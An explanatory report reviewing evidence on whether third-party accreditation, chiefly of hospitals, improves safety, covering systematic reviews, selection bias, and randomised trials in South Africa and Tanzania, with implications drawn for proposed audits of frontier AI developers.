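# Does third-party accreditation improve safety? The evidence and what it implies for audits of AI developers

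## What accreditation is and how it could make an activity safer

Accreditation is a formal judgement by an outside body that an organisation meets a standard. The body sends people to check the organisation against a list of requirements, grants or refuses approval, and usually repeats the check every few years. Hospitals are the best-known case. The American College of Surgeons started accrediting them about a hundred years ago, and *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (Brubakk, Vist and colleagues, 2015) reports that accreditation is an essential part of the health system in more than 70 countries. Factories and laboratories go through similar checks.

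People who set up accreditation schemes hope that the checks make organisations safer than they would otherwise be. Finding that accredited organisations are safer than others isn't enough to show this, because safer organisations may be more likely to apply (a selection effect).

The question became pressing in 2026, when lawmakers and companies turned to outside auditors to manage the risks of artificial intelligence. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes a bill that requires yearly third-party audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The governor signed it in July. In September, leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an external auditor, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'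 AI development*. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy & Technology reports more proposals from industry, state legislatures, Congress and the executive branch, and warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. These schemes are too new to have results, but hospitals and factories have had outside auditors for decades, and researchers have tried to measure their effect.

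### Telling the terms apart

According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025), people who write about AI policy often use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, and the words risk losing their meaning. An example from hospitals makes the differences easier to see.

Suppose a company builds a hospital. Before it can admit patients, it needs a licence, which is a government's permission to operate. Rooney and van Ostenberg (1999), in *Licensure, Accreditation, and Certification*, describe licensing as a test of minimum health and safety standards, such as emergency exits, clean water and radiation shielding, that does not judge the quality of care. To decide whether to grant the licence, officials carry out an inspection, in which they check the building and equipment themselves against the rules.

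Once open, the hospital may apply for accreditation, which is often voluntary and usually run by a non-governmental body. The accreditor's standards are higher than the legal minimum and are meant to be demanding but achievable. Every two or three years, a team of peers from other hospitals, called surveyors, visits to carry out an audit, a structured check of evidence against stated criteria that ends in a report. The accreditor then decides whether the findings are good enough for accreditation. The hospital's laboratory might separately seek certification, a written statement by an outside body that a product, system or organisation conforms to a named standard. An evaluation produces a measurement, such as the number of surgical patients who develop infections, and has no pass or fail result unless someone sets a threshold.

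Suppose a company trains an AI model that might help an attacker break into a power grid. In an evaluation, testers give the model hacking tasks and record how many it completes. In an inspection, an engineer visits the data centre to see who can reach the files that make up the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The auditor might rerun the hacking tasks, but would also read the company's promise to hold back any model that scores too high and look for evidence that managers kept it. Under some proposals described by the Center for Democracy & Technology, outside bodies would certify models against specific claims. Under others,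 a government body would approve each system before release, which amounts to licensing. Accreditation like that of hospitals would be a standing approval of the company and its safety practices as a whole, renewable at intervals.

Accreditation also has a second meaning, which causes confusion. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards for businesses, including ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 for environmental management, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) calls any third party's statement that a factory or a hospital meets requirements a certification. It reserves "accreditation" for a statement that a checking body is competent, impartial and consistent. In these terms, a hospital that has passed its survey would hold a certification, and only the surveyors' employer could hold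 an accreditation.

This report uses "accreditation" in the hospital sense and calls the ISO sense "approving the auditors". The distinction matters because writers on AI use the word in both senses. When Brundage and colleagues want governments to accredit auditing organisations, they mean approving the auditors, who would then audit the AI companies.

### The parties to a scheme

Five roles recur in almost every scheme, whatever the industry.

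| Role | Hospital | Factory with an ISO certificate | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | Often the accreditor itself | ISO | Legislatures, industry bodies, and the developer through its own safety policy |
| Undergoes the check | The hospital | The factory | The developer |
| Carries out the check | The accreditor's surveyors | A certification body | An auditing firm or non-profit |
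| Approves the checker | In many countries the government, by law or decree | An accreditation body, if the certifier has sought approval | Governments, in the proposal by Brundage and colleagues |
| Relies on the result | Patients, insurers, health ministries | Customers | Users, investors, insurers, governments |

One body can fill several of these roles. ISO and IEC allow a scheme's owner to be a government, a trade association or the checking body itself. An accreditor that writes the standard, sends the surveyors and makes the decision can become less strict at any of these steps without outsiders noticing, unless someone checks the accreditor. That check is often optional. ISO tells companies that a certification body doesn't need accreditation and may still be reputable without it. In health care, Shaw and colleagues surveyed 44 accreditation organisations and found that two-thirds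 had formal authorisation in national law or by official decree, according to *Accreditation a common quality enhancing strategy*.

A third party is a body that is neither the organisation under audit nor its customer. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who runs a company's internal audits under its control counts as a first party, along with the company. An outside firm that checks a supplier on a buyer's behalf counts as a second party, and so does a regulator acting for consumers. A third party may still take its fee from the organisation it audits. ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another body's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. An auditing firm that no hospital owns or directs is independent, but it may not be impartial if it badly wants next year's contract.

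The people at risk often have no part in the arrangement. A patient who arrives by ambulance did not choose the hospital for its accreditation, and the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have been customers of the company that built the model.

### From a standard to less harm

Researchers have paid little attention to how accreditation might work. Lewis and Hinchcliff (2023), in *Hospital accreditation*, gathered 33 reviews of the subject and found only three that made explicit use of theory. The basic mechanism is simple enough to write down, though. For an audit to reduce harm by finding a problem, five things must hold:

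1. The standard covers the real hazard.
2. The auditor can see the true state of affairs.
3. The auditor reports it.
4. The finding leads to a repair.
5. The repair reduces harm.

A hospital ward might store vials of concentrated potassium, which can kill a patient if injected undiluted, beside vials of saline. If the accreditation standard doesn't cover drug storage, the surveyor has no reason to check it. If it does, the surveyor still has to see how the ward stores drugs on a normal day. Staff who know the date of the visit can move the vials that morning and put them back in the evening. This is called gaming, which means changing what the auditor sees without a matching change in safety.

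A surveyor who does find the vials may leave them out of the report, from sympathy with fellow professionals or for fear of losing a client. Capture occurs when an auditor or accreditor comes to serve the interests of those it checks, and it would probably reduce the number of adverse findings, the results that report a failure or a hazard. If the report does include the vials, the hospital still has to act on it, and even a real fix may achieve less than hoped. For example, if potassium is now available only from a pharmacy that takes an hour to answer at night, nurses may start keeping a private supply.

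An AI audit can fail at the same points. Suppose a company's public model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but its own staff use a version without that safeguard. A standard that covers only released products will miss the internal version, although Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching outside users. Most third-party assessment of AI relies on public information and public products, so the auditor may never see the internal model. Developers that do give auditors more access typically do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Assessments do sometimes lead to fixes. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the UK and US governments' AI institutes found safety problems that developers then addressed. It is much harder to establish whether those fixes prevented any harm.

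Some invented numbers show what this does to a scheme. Suppose each of the five links holds 80 per cent of the time. The chance that all five hold together is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33 per cent. A scheme in which every part works four times out of five would fail on two hazards out of three. Even the 33 per cent is generous to the audit, because staff would have found and fixed some of those hazards without it.

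The multiplication assumes that the links are independent, so that a break in one makes a break in another neither more nor less likely. Without independence, the same figures for each link can give very different results for the whole chain. If four out of five hospitals have every link in order and the fifth has none, each link holds in 80 per cent of the hospitals, and so does the whole chain. If instead each hospital has one broken link, different in each, every link still holds in 80 per cent of hospitals but the whole chain holds in none. In real schemes, the links could tend to fail together or separately. A well-run hospital probably both shows its surveyors more and acts on what they report. But a company that expects an adverse finding to force an expensive repair has more reason to hide the problem, so strengthening the link between finding and repair could reduce what the auditor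 sees.

A weak link also limits how much improving the other links can help. If the auditor sees the true state of affairs only 20 per cent of the time and the other four links each still hold 80 per cent of the time, the whole chain holds about 8 per cent of the time. Perfecting the standard would raise that to about 10 per cent. Doubling the auditor's chance of seeing the truth to 40 per cent would raise it to about 16 per cent.

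### Other ways to help, and to do damage

An audit might improve safety even if the auditor finds nothing, because organisations prepare for it. When the hospital service in the Faroe Islands sought its first accreditation, staff who had never taken part in systematic quality work had to write many new guidelines, monitor the care they gave and act where it fell short. *The association between first-time accreditation and the delivery of recommended care* describes this preparation as a possibly critical step in how accreditation works. Brundage and colleagues expect that AI developers will similarly invest earlier in safeguards because they know a review is coming. For preparation to improve safety, the standard must cover the right hazards, and staff probably also have to believe that the auditor would notice shortcomings.

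Accreditation can also help peers learn from one another. A surveyor who normally runs a hospital can share ideas with the hospital under review and learn from it. Auditors who work with several AI companies could likewise spot common patterns and pass on safeguards that work, although developers that guard their methods from competitors will want limits on what auditors may share.

Accreditation could also make safety more profitable by helping safer companies attract customers. In the interviews for *Implementation and staff perceptions of a quality assurance system*, staff at a Finnish private hospital connected accreditation with the hospital's reputation and with attracting customers. For AI, Brundage and colleagues argue that without audits a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, and that credible audits would let buyers and insurers tell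 the two apart. This seems right, but buyers can see only the certificate, so they reward companies that are good at obtaining certificates. That improves safety only if certificates are harder for unsafe companies to get. Several of the Finnish interviewees felt that the burden of accreditation sometimes overshadowed its practical benefits.

That burden is the most obvious way accreditation could do harm. *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety* describes the process as expensive and time-consuming for a hospital, and its economic consequences as poorly documented. Lewis and Hinchcliff found that the burden is heavier for smaller organisations and that it takes some staff time away from patients.

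For *What Impact Does Accreditation Have on Workplaces?*, Alshamsi, Thomson and Santos (2020) interviewed 27 health workers at three public hospitals in the United Arab Emirates and held four group discussions with staff from primary care centres. All the hospitals and centres had just gone through their first accreditation. Staff described longer hours, a faster pace, time pressure and conflicting information before the visit, and thought that patients' care had suffered. Interviews with volunteers cannot show how large these effects were, and a first accreditation may well be the hardest. A similar problem may have arisen in the Faroe Islands, where care did not improve consistently across all groups of patients. The study there lists the heavy workload of preparing as one possible explanation.

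False reassurance is harder to see, and it could be worse. An accreditation visit gives only a snapshot, and critics quoted by Lewis and Hinchcliff note that safety failures still occur in accredited hospitals. AI audits go out of date faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when the auditor reached it can mislead within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it. The danger depends on how much others rely on the audit. Brundage and colleagues see it as a benefit that businesses and government agencies could use a shared assessment instead of each trying to evaluate an AI system alone. This saves a great deal of duplicated work if the audit is sound, but if it is wrong, they all make the same mistake and have given up the separate checks that might have caught it.

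## Reading the systematic reviews of hospital accreditation

Researchers have published more than a hundred studies of hospital accreditation and dozens of reviews of those studies. In a systematic review, the reviewers set rules for which studies count, search databases for every study that fits, and judge what the studies show together. The most favourable reviewers conclude that accreditation promotes patient safety, while the strictest conclude that its effect is uncertain. They disagree largely because they include different studies, and many of those included by the favourable reviewers could have reported good results even if accreditation did nothing.

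### Six reviews and their rules

Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, has some of the strictest rules about which studies a review can include. Its review *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016) included only studies whose designs give some idea of what would have happened without the inspection. In a randomised trial, chance decides which hospitals take part. A controlled before-and-after study follows hospitals with and without inspection over the same period. An interrupted time series uses repeated measurements to check whether the trend changes when inspection starts, and may have no comparison hospitals. Out of 3,941 records, two studies qualified: a randomised trial of accreditation in South Africa, and a time series of infections in English hospitals under a government inspection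 programme. The 2011 version of the review included the same two studies.

Brubakk and colleagues used similar inclusion rules but also accepted earlier reviews. They included the South African trial and three reviews that each covered the same trial.

Other reviews included far more studies. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) included any peer-reviewed quantitative study from the previous two decades and found 76. *Impact of hospital accreditation on quality improvement in healthcare* (Alhawajreh, Paterson and Jackson, 2023) called for controlled designs in its written criteria, but eight of its 21 studies were qualitative, and most of the observational ones were cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers took measurements at only one point in time.

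*Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, by Vuohijoki, Ristolainen and colleagues (2025), covers only Joint Commission International, the most widely used international accreditor. It excluded articles that included non-accredited hospitals, so nearly all of its 14 studies compare hospitals with their own earlier performance. Lewis and Hinchcliff wrote an umbrella review, a review of other reviews.

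| Review | Last search | Included | What the reviewers admitted | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brubakk and colleagues | July 2014 | 1 trial, 3 reviews | Controlled studies, time series and systematic reviews | Too little evidence to conclude anything |
| Flodgren and colleagues | June 2015 | 2 studies | Controlled studies and time series | Effect uncertain, with very low certainty of evidence |
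| Hussein and colleagues | February 2020 | 76 studies | Any peer-reviewed quantitative study of hospital-wide accreditation | Accreditation stimulates better performance and patient safety, though causation is unproven |
| Lewis and Hinchcliff | October 2021 | 33 reviews | Published reviews in English, of any kind | Insufficient evidence; favourable results are only associations |
| Alhawajreh and colleagues | December 2022 | 21 studies | Controlled studies on paper, mostly weaker designs in practice | Inconsistent findings and scant evidence of effectiveness |
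| Vuohijoki and colleagues | September 2024 | 14 studies | Before-and-after studies of one accreditor's hospitals | Improvements in 13 of 14 studies, but accreditation's own share is unclear |

Kanyal and Ghewade (2025) present *Evaluating quality improvement in tertiary care hospital before and after NABH accreditation* as a systematic review, but its abstract describes a comparison of one hospital before and after it gained accreditation from India's national board, so the paper does not belong in this table.

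### Better processes, uncertain outcomes

The evidence for accreditation is better on process measures than on outcome measures. Process measures record whether staff took a prescribed step, such as giving a drug on time, and outcome measures record harm or benefit to patients, such as deaths or infections. After Hussein and colleagues set aside the poor-quality studies, 26 studies of clinical performance measures remained, of which 18 were favourable and eight showed no real change. Staff surveys also tended to show a better safety culture (the attitudes to safety that staff share), although only a handful of studies measured it. Patients seem to have noticed little, since only three of 12 studies of their satisfaction and experience were favourable.

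We should expect processes to improve, because accreditors ask hospitals to change them and hospitals know in advance which ones surveyors will look at. The improvement shows that hospitals respond to the standard, which is only one step toward reducing harm.

Counts of recorded errors are hard to interpret because both a fall and a rise can be treated as improvement. Four of the studies that Vuohijoki and colleagues reviewed dealt with medicines, and all four showed improvement. In one Chinese hospital, recorded errors by nurses giving medicines fell from 143 in the first half of 2012 to 64 in the first half of 2014. But Lewis and Hinchcliff list more incident reports among the favourable findings on safety, presumably as a sign that staff have become more willing to admit mistakes. Neither change is strong evidence of safety unless researchers look for errors directly rather than rely on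 reports.

Hussein and colleagues describe the effect of accreditation on length of stay as consistently positive, meaning that patients went home sooner. Shorter stays save money and give patients less time to catch an infection, but a hospital could also shorten them by discharging people too early. The same review found no link between accreditation and readmissions within 30 days, which is mildly reassuring. The finding on length of stay may not hold everywhere, however. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, a study with comparison hospitals, found that the average stay grew by 0.10 days after accreditation.

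The studies conflict on whether accreditation reduces deaths. Hussein and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of deaths in hospital. The favourable ones came from only two programmes, one American and one Danish, and some of them compared hospitals that complied closely with the accreditation standards with hospitals that complied poorly. Such a comparison suggests that surveyors can tell better hospitals from worse ones, but it doesn't show that accreditation caused the difference, because both groups were in the programme. Other studies found no link between accreditation and mortality. The results on infections also conflict.

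The review counts 15 of 20 studies of clinical outcomes as favourable and none as unfavourable. This count combines length of stay with mortality, so it makes the evidence on deaths look stronger than it is. Lewis and Hinchcliff kept safety separate from effectiveness and found that most of the 16 reviews that reported on safety were inconclusive.

### How selection creates a difference

Many of these studies compare accredited hospitals with others at one point in time. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a country has 100 hospitals of equal size with similar patients. Sixty are well run, and 9 per cent of their patients die. The other 40 are poorly run, and 11 per cent die. Accreditation is voluntary, and 80 per cent of the well-run hospitals apply, but only 30 per cent of the poorly run ones do. Every applicant is accredited, and accreditation has no effect.

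| | Well run (9% mortality) | Poorly run (11% mortality) | All hospitals in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited | 48 | 12 | 60 hospitals, 9.4% mortality |
| Not accredited | 12 | 28 | 40 hospitals, 10.4% mortality |

The mortality of each group is the average over its hospitals:

(48 × 9% + 12 × 11%) ÷ 60 = 9.4%

(12 × 9% + 28 × 11%) ÷ 40 = 10.4%

Mortality is one percentage point lower in accredited hospitals, and a researcher with data on enough patients would find the difference highly statistically significant. More data would not remove the bias, because it comes from which hospitals applied for accreditation. Adjusting for the patients' ages and illnesses, as researchers usually do, would not remove it either, because the patients are alike and the hospitals differ in how managers run them.

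Selection can also exaggerate a real benefit. If accreditation lowered mortality by 0.2 percentage points in every hospital that obtained it, mortality would be 9.2 per cent in accredited hospitals and 10.4 per cent in the rest. The apparent benefit would be 1.2 points, six times the real one.

The bias can also make an ineffective scheme look harmful. Suppose the government presses struggling hospitals to apply, so that 80 per cent of poorly run hospitals seek accreditation but only 30 per cent of well-run ones do. If accreditation had no effect, mortality would be about 10.3 per cent in the accredited group and 9.3 per cent in the rest. Lewis and Hinchcliff note that voluntary accreditation appeals to high-performing, well-resourced hospitals, so the bias in voluntary schemes probably tends to favour accreditation.

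A real case looks much like the example. The Joint Commission, a US accreditor, began to certify hospitals as stroke centres in November 2003. In *Stroke patient outcomes in US hospitals*, Lichtman, Allen and colleagues (2009) studied 366,551 stroke patients treated in 5,070 hospitals in 2002, before the programme existed. In the 317 hospitals that would be certified by June 2007, 9.8 per cent of patients died within 30 days, compared with 11.3 per cent in the other hospitals. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of death were still 8 per cent lower in the future stroke centres. Anyone making the same comparison a few years later could have mistaken this existing difference for an effect of certification.

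### Why the reviewers disagree

Study design explains much of the disagreement. Of the 76 studies that Hussein and colleagues included, 29 were cross-sectional, 30 compared measurements before and after accreditation, and only one was a randomised trial. A 2011 review by Alkhenizan and Shaw reported significant benefits in 16 of 26 studies and concluded that accreditation improves the process of care. Brubakk and colleagues applied stricter standards to that review. They found that ten of the 26 studies concerned hospital accreditation and that only one of those ten, the South African trial already mentioned, had a comparison group of hospitals.

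A before-and-after study compares a hospital with itself, which avoids the simplest form of the selection effect, but hospitals also change for other reasons. The English inspection programme targeted MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. When Flodgren and colleagues reanalysed the figures, they found that quarterly MRSA infections were already falling by about 108 each quarter before the inspections began, and fell by about 83 each quarter afterwards. A researcher who compared only the totals before and after would have seen a large improvement and might have credited the inspectors, although the decline had not sped up. This problem affects most of the studies that Vuohijoki and colleagues reviewed, and they acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement hospitals could have achieved without accreditation.

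A review's findings also depend on how the reviewers classify each study. One of the 13 studies that Vuohijoki and colleagues count as showing positive changes followed 27 measures at a hospital in Abu Dhabi. Accreditation had a negative effect on the later trend in 48 per cent of the measures and a positive effect in 4 per cent. Overall performance was still well above its starting level three years later, so the "positive" label is defensible, but it simplifies the result. Reviewers can also differ over which studies are randomised. Alhawajreh and colleagues classify a nationwide Danish study from 2016 as randomised, but Hussein and colleagues, whose search covered that year, count only the South African trial.

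The number of reviews also makes the evidence look larger than it is, and reviews that agree may be repeating one another. Of the 33 reviews that Lewis and Hinchcliff gathered, 14 include the same South African trial. The 33 also include both versions of the Cochrane review, which rest on the same two studies, and a review by Brubakk and colleagues that draws on the first Cochrane version. Another of the 33, a Norwegian report from 2009, found no eligible studies. Brubakk, who had worked on that report, later wrote with colleagues that the 2009 search had missed the South African trial because it was available only as grey literature, meaning work published outside journals and commercial publishers.

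Some reviewers have ties to accreditors. Hussein, the first author of one review, lists the hospital accreditation department of Saudi Arabia's national accreditor as an affiliation. This doesn't make the review wrong, and it reports both that accreditation consistently increased staff stress and that the evidence on causation is inconclusive. But it concludes that accreditation "stimulates performance improvement and patient safety", which is a causal claim that its own evidence doesn't support. Hussein and colleagues argue that improvements would be welcome even if they came from other changes that accreditation had prompted. They are right, but a study without a comparison group can't show that accreditation prompted those changes. Brubakk and colleagues describe accreditation as a thriving industry that many people may profit from promoting, so readers have reason to look closely at who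 did the research.

Favourable findings may also be easier to publish. Suppose researchers complete 40 studies, half of them favourable. If journals accept 16 of the favourable studies but only eight of the others, a reviewer who searches only journals will find that two-thirds of the studies are favourable. Nobody knows how large this effect is for accreditation. Flodgren and colleagues had too few studies to test for it, and Hussein and colleagues did not search the grey literature. The one randomised trial that every strict reviewer relies on found little effect on most of its quality indicators and never appeared in a journal. Still, journals do publish disappointing results about accreditation, including many in the review by Hussein and colleagues, so publication bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

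The evidence is mixed on whether reviews that favour accreditation are less careful than the others. Brubakk and colleagues scored three earlier reviews and their own on an 11-point checklist. They gave 9 to the Cochrane review and to their own, and 6 and 7 to two reviews that were more favourable to accreditation. Lewis and Hinchcliff used a different checklist on many more reviews and found that quality did not seem to explain major differences in conclusions. Reviewers who follow good practice can still end up with weak studies, and their conclusions then depend on how much proof they think a health system needs before it recommends accreditation.

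### Is accreditation too complex to test?

Defenders of accreditation can reply that the strict reviewers are asking for the wrong kind of proof. Accreditation is a complex intervention that combines standards, self-assessment, training, a visit, a report and follow-up, and each hospital carries these out in its own way alongside its other activities. Brubakk and colleagues, who are not enthusiastic about accreditation, cite the UK Medical Research Council on how hard it is to identify the "active ingredient" of such an intervention. Flodgren and colleagues add that an inspection's direct influence probably weakens as it passes from the organisation to its staff and then to its patients, and that the effects may take several years to appear. A controlled study could therefore find no effect because it ended too soon or measured something too far removed from the inspection. Hussein and colleagues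 say that a lack of firm evidence for an effect is not evidence that there is none.

Part of this reply fails, because researchers can test the package without knowing which ingredient works. They can assign some hospitals to go through accreditation and others to wait, then compare the two groups. Flodgren and colleagues see no obvious reason not to run such a trial, and the South African researchers did run one. According to Brubakk and colleagues, the South African researchers shortened the follow-up because the comparison hospitals wanted accreditation too. That is a reason to plan a longer trial, perhaps with a guaranteed later start for the hospitals that wait.

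Variation between hospitals doesn't rule out a trial either. If accreditation lowers mortality by one point in a quarter of hospitals and does nothing in the rest, a trial would on average find a fall of 0.25 points. That average wouldn't show which hospitals benefited, and it would be worth studying what was different about them. But a health ministry that introduced the same scheme across similar hospitals could expect the same average fall.

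Controlled studies can also detect effects of accreditation. In the South African trial, compliance with the accreditor's standards rose sharply in the hospitals that took part in accreditation and stayed flat in the others. The study in Mexico found no significant overall improvement in the effectiveness, efficiency or safety of care, but it did find a fall in one measure of bloodstream infections and a possible rise in deaths.

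The defenders have a stronger argument about small effects. A hospital with 5,000 patients a year and 10 per cent mortality has about 500 deaths a year. If accreditation prevented one death in every 500 patients, it would have about 490. Chance alone typically moves the yearly number by about 21, so nobody could detect the benefit in one hospital over one year. Hussein and colleagues report that 21 of their 76 studies looked at a single hospital. With 100 such hospitals in each group, accreditation would prevent about 1,000 deaths a year, while chance would typically move the difference between the groups by about 300. Real hospitals also differ for reasons other than chance, so a study would need to be larger or run for longer.

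Even a small benefit could justify the cost of accreditation. Vuohijoki and colleagues cite Belgian hospitals whose first accreditation cost a median of 0.2 per cent of operating income and whose second cost 0.05 per cent. Ten fewer deaths a year would be well worth that cost. A small study that finds no fall in deaths is therefore evidence against a large effect, but hardly any evidence against a smaller one that would still justify the expense.

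If the effect of accreditation is small, slow and mixed up with other reforms, a before-and-after study is even less likely than a trial to isolate it, and a selection effect of one percentage point would obscure it. Defenders of accreditation who discount the controlled studies as too blunt to detect the effect therefore can't rely on these weaker studies instead.

The pattern of results doesn't settle the matter either. Researchers should find clear improvements in processes and faint ones in mortality whether the benefits of accreditation weaken before they reach patients or hospitals merely learn to do what surveyors check. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow many hospitals for years, measure harm independently of the accreditor, and compare accredited hospitals with ones that were unaccredited for reasons other than their own choice. Flodgren and colleagues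 point to one opportunity to do this, when a government makes inspection compulsory. Inspection then covers every hospital, not only volunteers, and if it starts in some hospitals before others, those still waiting can serve as the comparison.

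## What trials and natural experiments in health care found

Researchers in South Africa, Tanzania, Kenya and Norway randomly chose which hospitals or clinics went through a programme of outside checks, or when they did. This avoids the selection effect, because a well-run hospital is as likely as a badly run one to land in either group. In South Africa, Tanzania and Kenya, the hospitals and clinics in the programme scored better on the auditors' checklist, but researchers who measured care in other ways found little or no improvement. In Norway, inspectors focused on one dangerous illness, and patients who had it got faster treatment. Only the Norwegian researchers could compare deaths, and they couldn't show that the inspections had prevented any.

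### Accreditation in South African hospitals

The South African trial that the strict reviewers rely on took place in KwaZulu-Natal. In 1998 the province hired a non-profit accreditor, the Council for Health Services Accreditation of Southern Africa (COHSASA), to work with its public hospitals. Salmon, Heavens and colleagues followed 20 of them in *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (2003). Ten were randomly assigned to start at once and ten to wait about two years.

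COHSASA's staff helped each hospital assess itself against about 6,000 criteria, wrote a report on where it fell short and coached it through the improvements. Surveyors who had taken no part in the coaching then spent about three days checking the hospital. To gain full accreditation, a hospital had to score at least 80 per cent in every listed service, from surgery to laundry.

Average compliance with the standards rose from 48 to 78 per cent in the hospitals that went through the programme, and stayed at 43 per cent in those waiting for it. These figures exclude one very large hospital that postponed its final survey. On the 424 criteria that COHSASA considers critical, compliance rose from 38 to 76 per cent in the programme hospitals and from 37 to 38 per cent in the waiting hospitals. COHSASA organised the surveys and knew which hospitals were in its programme, so leniency could explain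 some of the rise in average compliance, but it seems unlikely to explain all 30 points. Only one hospital reached full accreditation before the study ended.

A separate research team measured eight quality indicators in both groups, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if accreditation had no effect.

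| Indicator | Change in programme hospitals | Change in waiting hospitals | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' opinion of care and teamwork | +1.5 | −4.2 | +5.7 | 0.03 |
| Patient satisfaction | +4.6 | +3.1 | +1.5 | 0.48 |
| Patients' education about their medicines | +0.2 | −1.5 | +1.7 | 0.40 |
| Staff can find medical records | −7.9 | −11.0 | +3.1 | 0.49 |
| Medical records are complete | +2.0 | −3.7 | +5.7 | 0.11 |
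| Surgical notes are complete | +2.5 | +4.4 | −1.9 | 0.49 |
| Ward medicines have proper labels | +15.8 | +4.0 | +11.8 | 0.11 |
| Sanitation | +3.1 | +5.5 | −2.4 | 0.64 |

Only the nurses' opinion showed a statistically significant difference at the usual threshold (p < 0.05). This is weak evidence, because with eight independent indicators and no real effects, the chance that at least one would reach that threshold by luck is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about one in three. The nurses also knew whether their hospital was seeking accreditation, and most of the difference came from a fall in the waiting hospitals.

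The accreditor's scores for hygiene differed widely from what the researchers observed. In the programme hospitals, the accreditor's score for infection control rose from 45 per cent to 88 per cent by the final survey. At about that time, the researchers found soap in only 44 per cent of the wards they visited in these hospitals, and working toilets in 77 per cent. COHSASA's standards required hospitals to establish systems and procedures, and hospitals could apparently do much of this without keeping their wards supplied with soap.

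The timing of the trial's measurements is a serious weakness. The research team took the first set about ten months after the accreditor's first survey of the programme hospitals, and the second only nine months later. The programme hospitals might have made their biggest improvements before the first measurements. Salmon and colleagues doubt this, because the two groups looked alike on most indicators at that point. But the programme hospitals were already 20 points ahead on the labelling of medicines and almost ten points ahead on sanitation. Without a baseline from before the programme began, nobody can tell whether these differences were due to chance or an early benefit of the programme.

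The trial was also small, with ten hospitals in each group. The researchers sized it to detect a 25-point rise in compliance, which takes only a few hospitals. A 12-point difference in the labelling of medicines would matter to patients, but in a trial this small it could easily be due to chance.

The trial also provides no evidence about deaths. The researchers had planned to count newborn deaths and infected surgical wounds, but hospitals recorded the deaths too inconsistently, and too few hospitals both performed surgery regularly and kept full records of infections. Brubakk and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias, partly because the researchers dropped these measures and partly because the accreditor had helped to choose the indicators. In a commentary printed with the report, the accreditor's chief executive and two co-authors blamed the disappointing indicator results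 on badly timed and poorly planned data collection. They had an obvious interest in blaming the data collection, but they were right that it was badly timed.

### Stepwise certification in Tanzania

A much larger trial in Tanzania avoided several of these problems. It studied SafeCare, a programme for clinics that could never afford to meet international hospital standards. Assessors from the non-profit PharmAccess score each clinic against 170 standards and place it on one of five levels, and the clinic earns certificates as it moves up. King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care*, recruited 237 private and church-run facilities, more than half of them dispensaries, the smallest kind. After all of them had a first assessment, 118 were randomly assigned to receive an improvement plan, visits from a mentor, training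 and the option of a loan, while the other 119 received only a simple report. The trial therefore tests what the help adds to an assessment, and provides little evidence about the effect of the assessment alone.

The researchers tried hard to observe ordinary care. About 21 months after the facilities joined, fieldworkers watched 5,425 encounters between staff and patients and recorded 29,608 moments that called for a step to prevent infection, such as using a new needle to draw blood. Later, healthy fieldworkers made 909 visits posing as patients with asthma, tuberculosis, a fever that was not malaria, or a cold-like infection, and noted what treatment they got. Managers had agreed to undercover visits but didn't know the dates, and neither they nor SafeCare's staff knew which measures of care the researchers would use, so it would have been very hard for facilities to improve their care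 just for the study.

After about two years, the facilities that got help scored 55.2 per cent on SafeCare's standards, compared with 50.8 per cent for the others. Their staff took the right step against infection 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 54.7 per cent. They treated 27.0 per cent of the undercover patients correctly, compared with 29.2 per cent.

For correct treatment, the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 8.6 percentage points worse to 3.1 points better, so SafeCare is unlikely to have greatly improved how staff treated these illnesses. For infection control, it runs from 0.2 points worse to 4.7 points better. After King and colleagues adjusted for differences in the patients and situations that the fieldworkers saw, the gain was 2.3 points and just reached statistical significance. A small benefit is therefore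 quite possible, but staff in the SafeCare group still cleaned their hands on fewer than one in ten of the occasions when they should have.

The clinics did not receive the full SafeCare programme. Mentors made an average of 3.1 of the five planned visits, facilities attended an average of 0.6 training sessions instead of two, and only two of the 118 took out a loan. However, King and colleagues say this level of support is not unusual for SafeCare elsewhere in Africa, and they put the cost at just over $8,000 per facility. A health ministry deciding whether to pay for the programme should therefore take the result seriously, although a better-funded version might do more.

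The comparison facilities' scores also rose, by 8.7 points over the period. Nearly all the facilities in the trial also underwent a government assessment that awarded stars and could lead to closure, and 73 per cent took part in some other quality programme. SafeCare may therefore have had less to add than it would have had in a country with no other checks.

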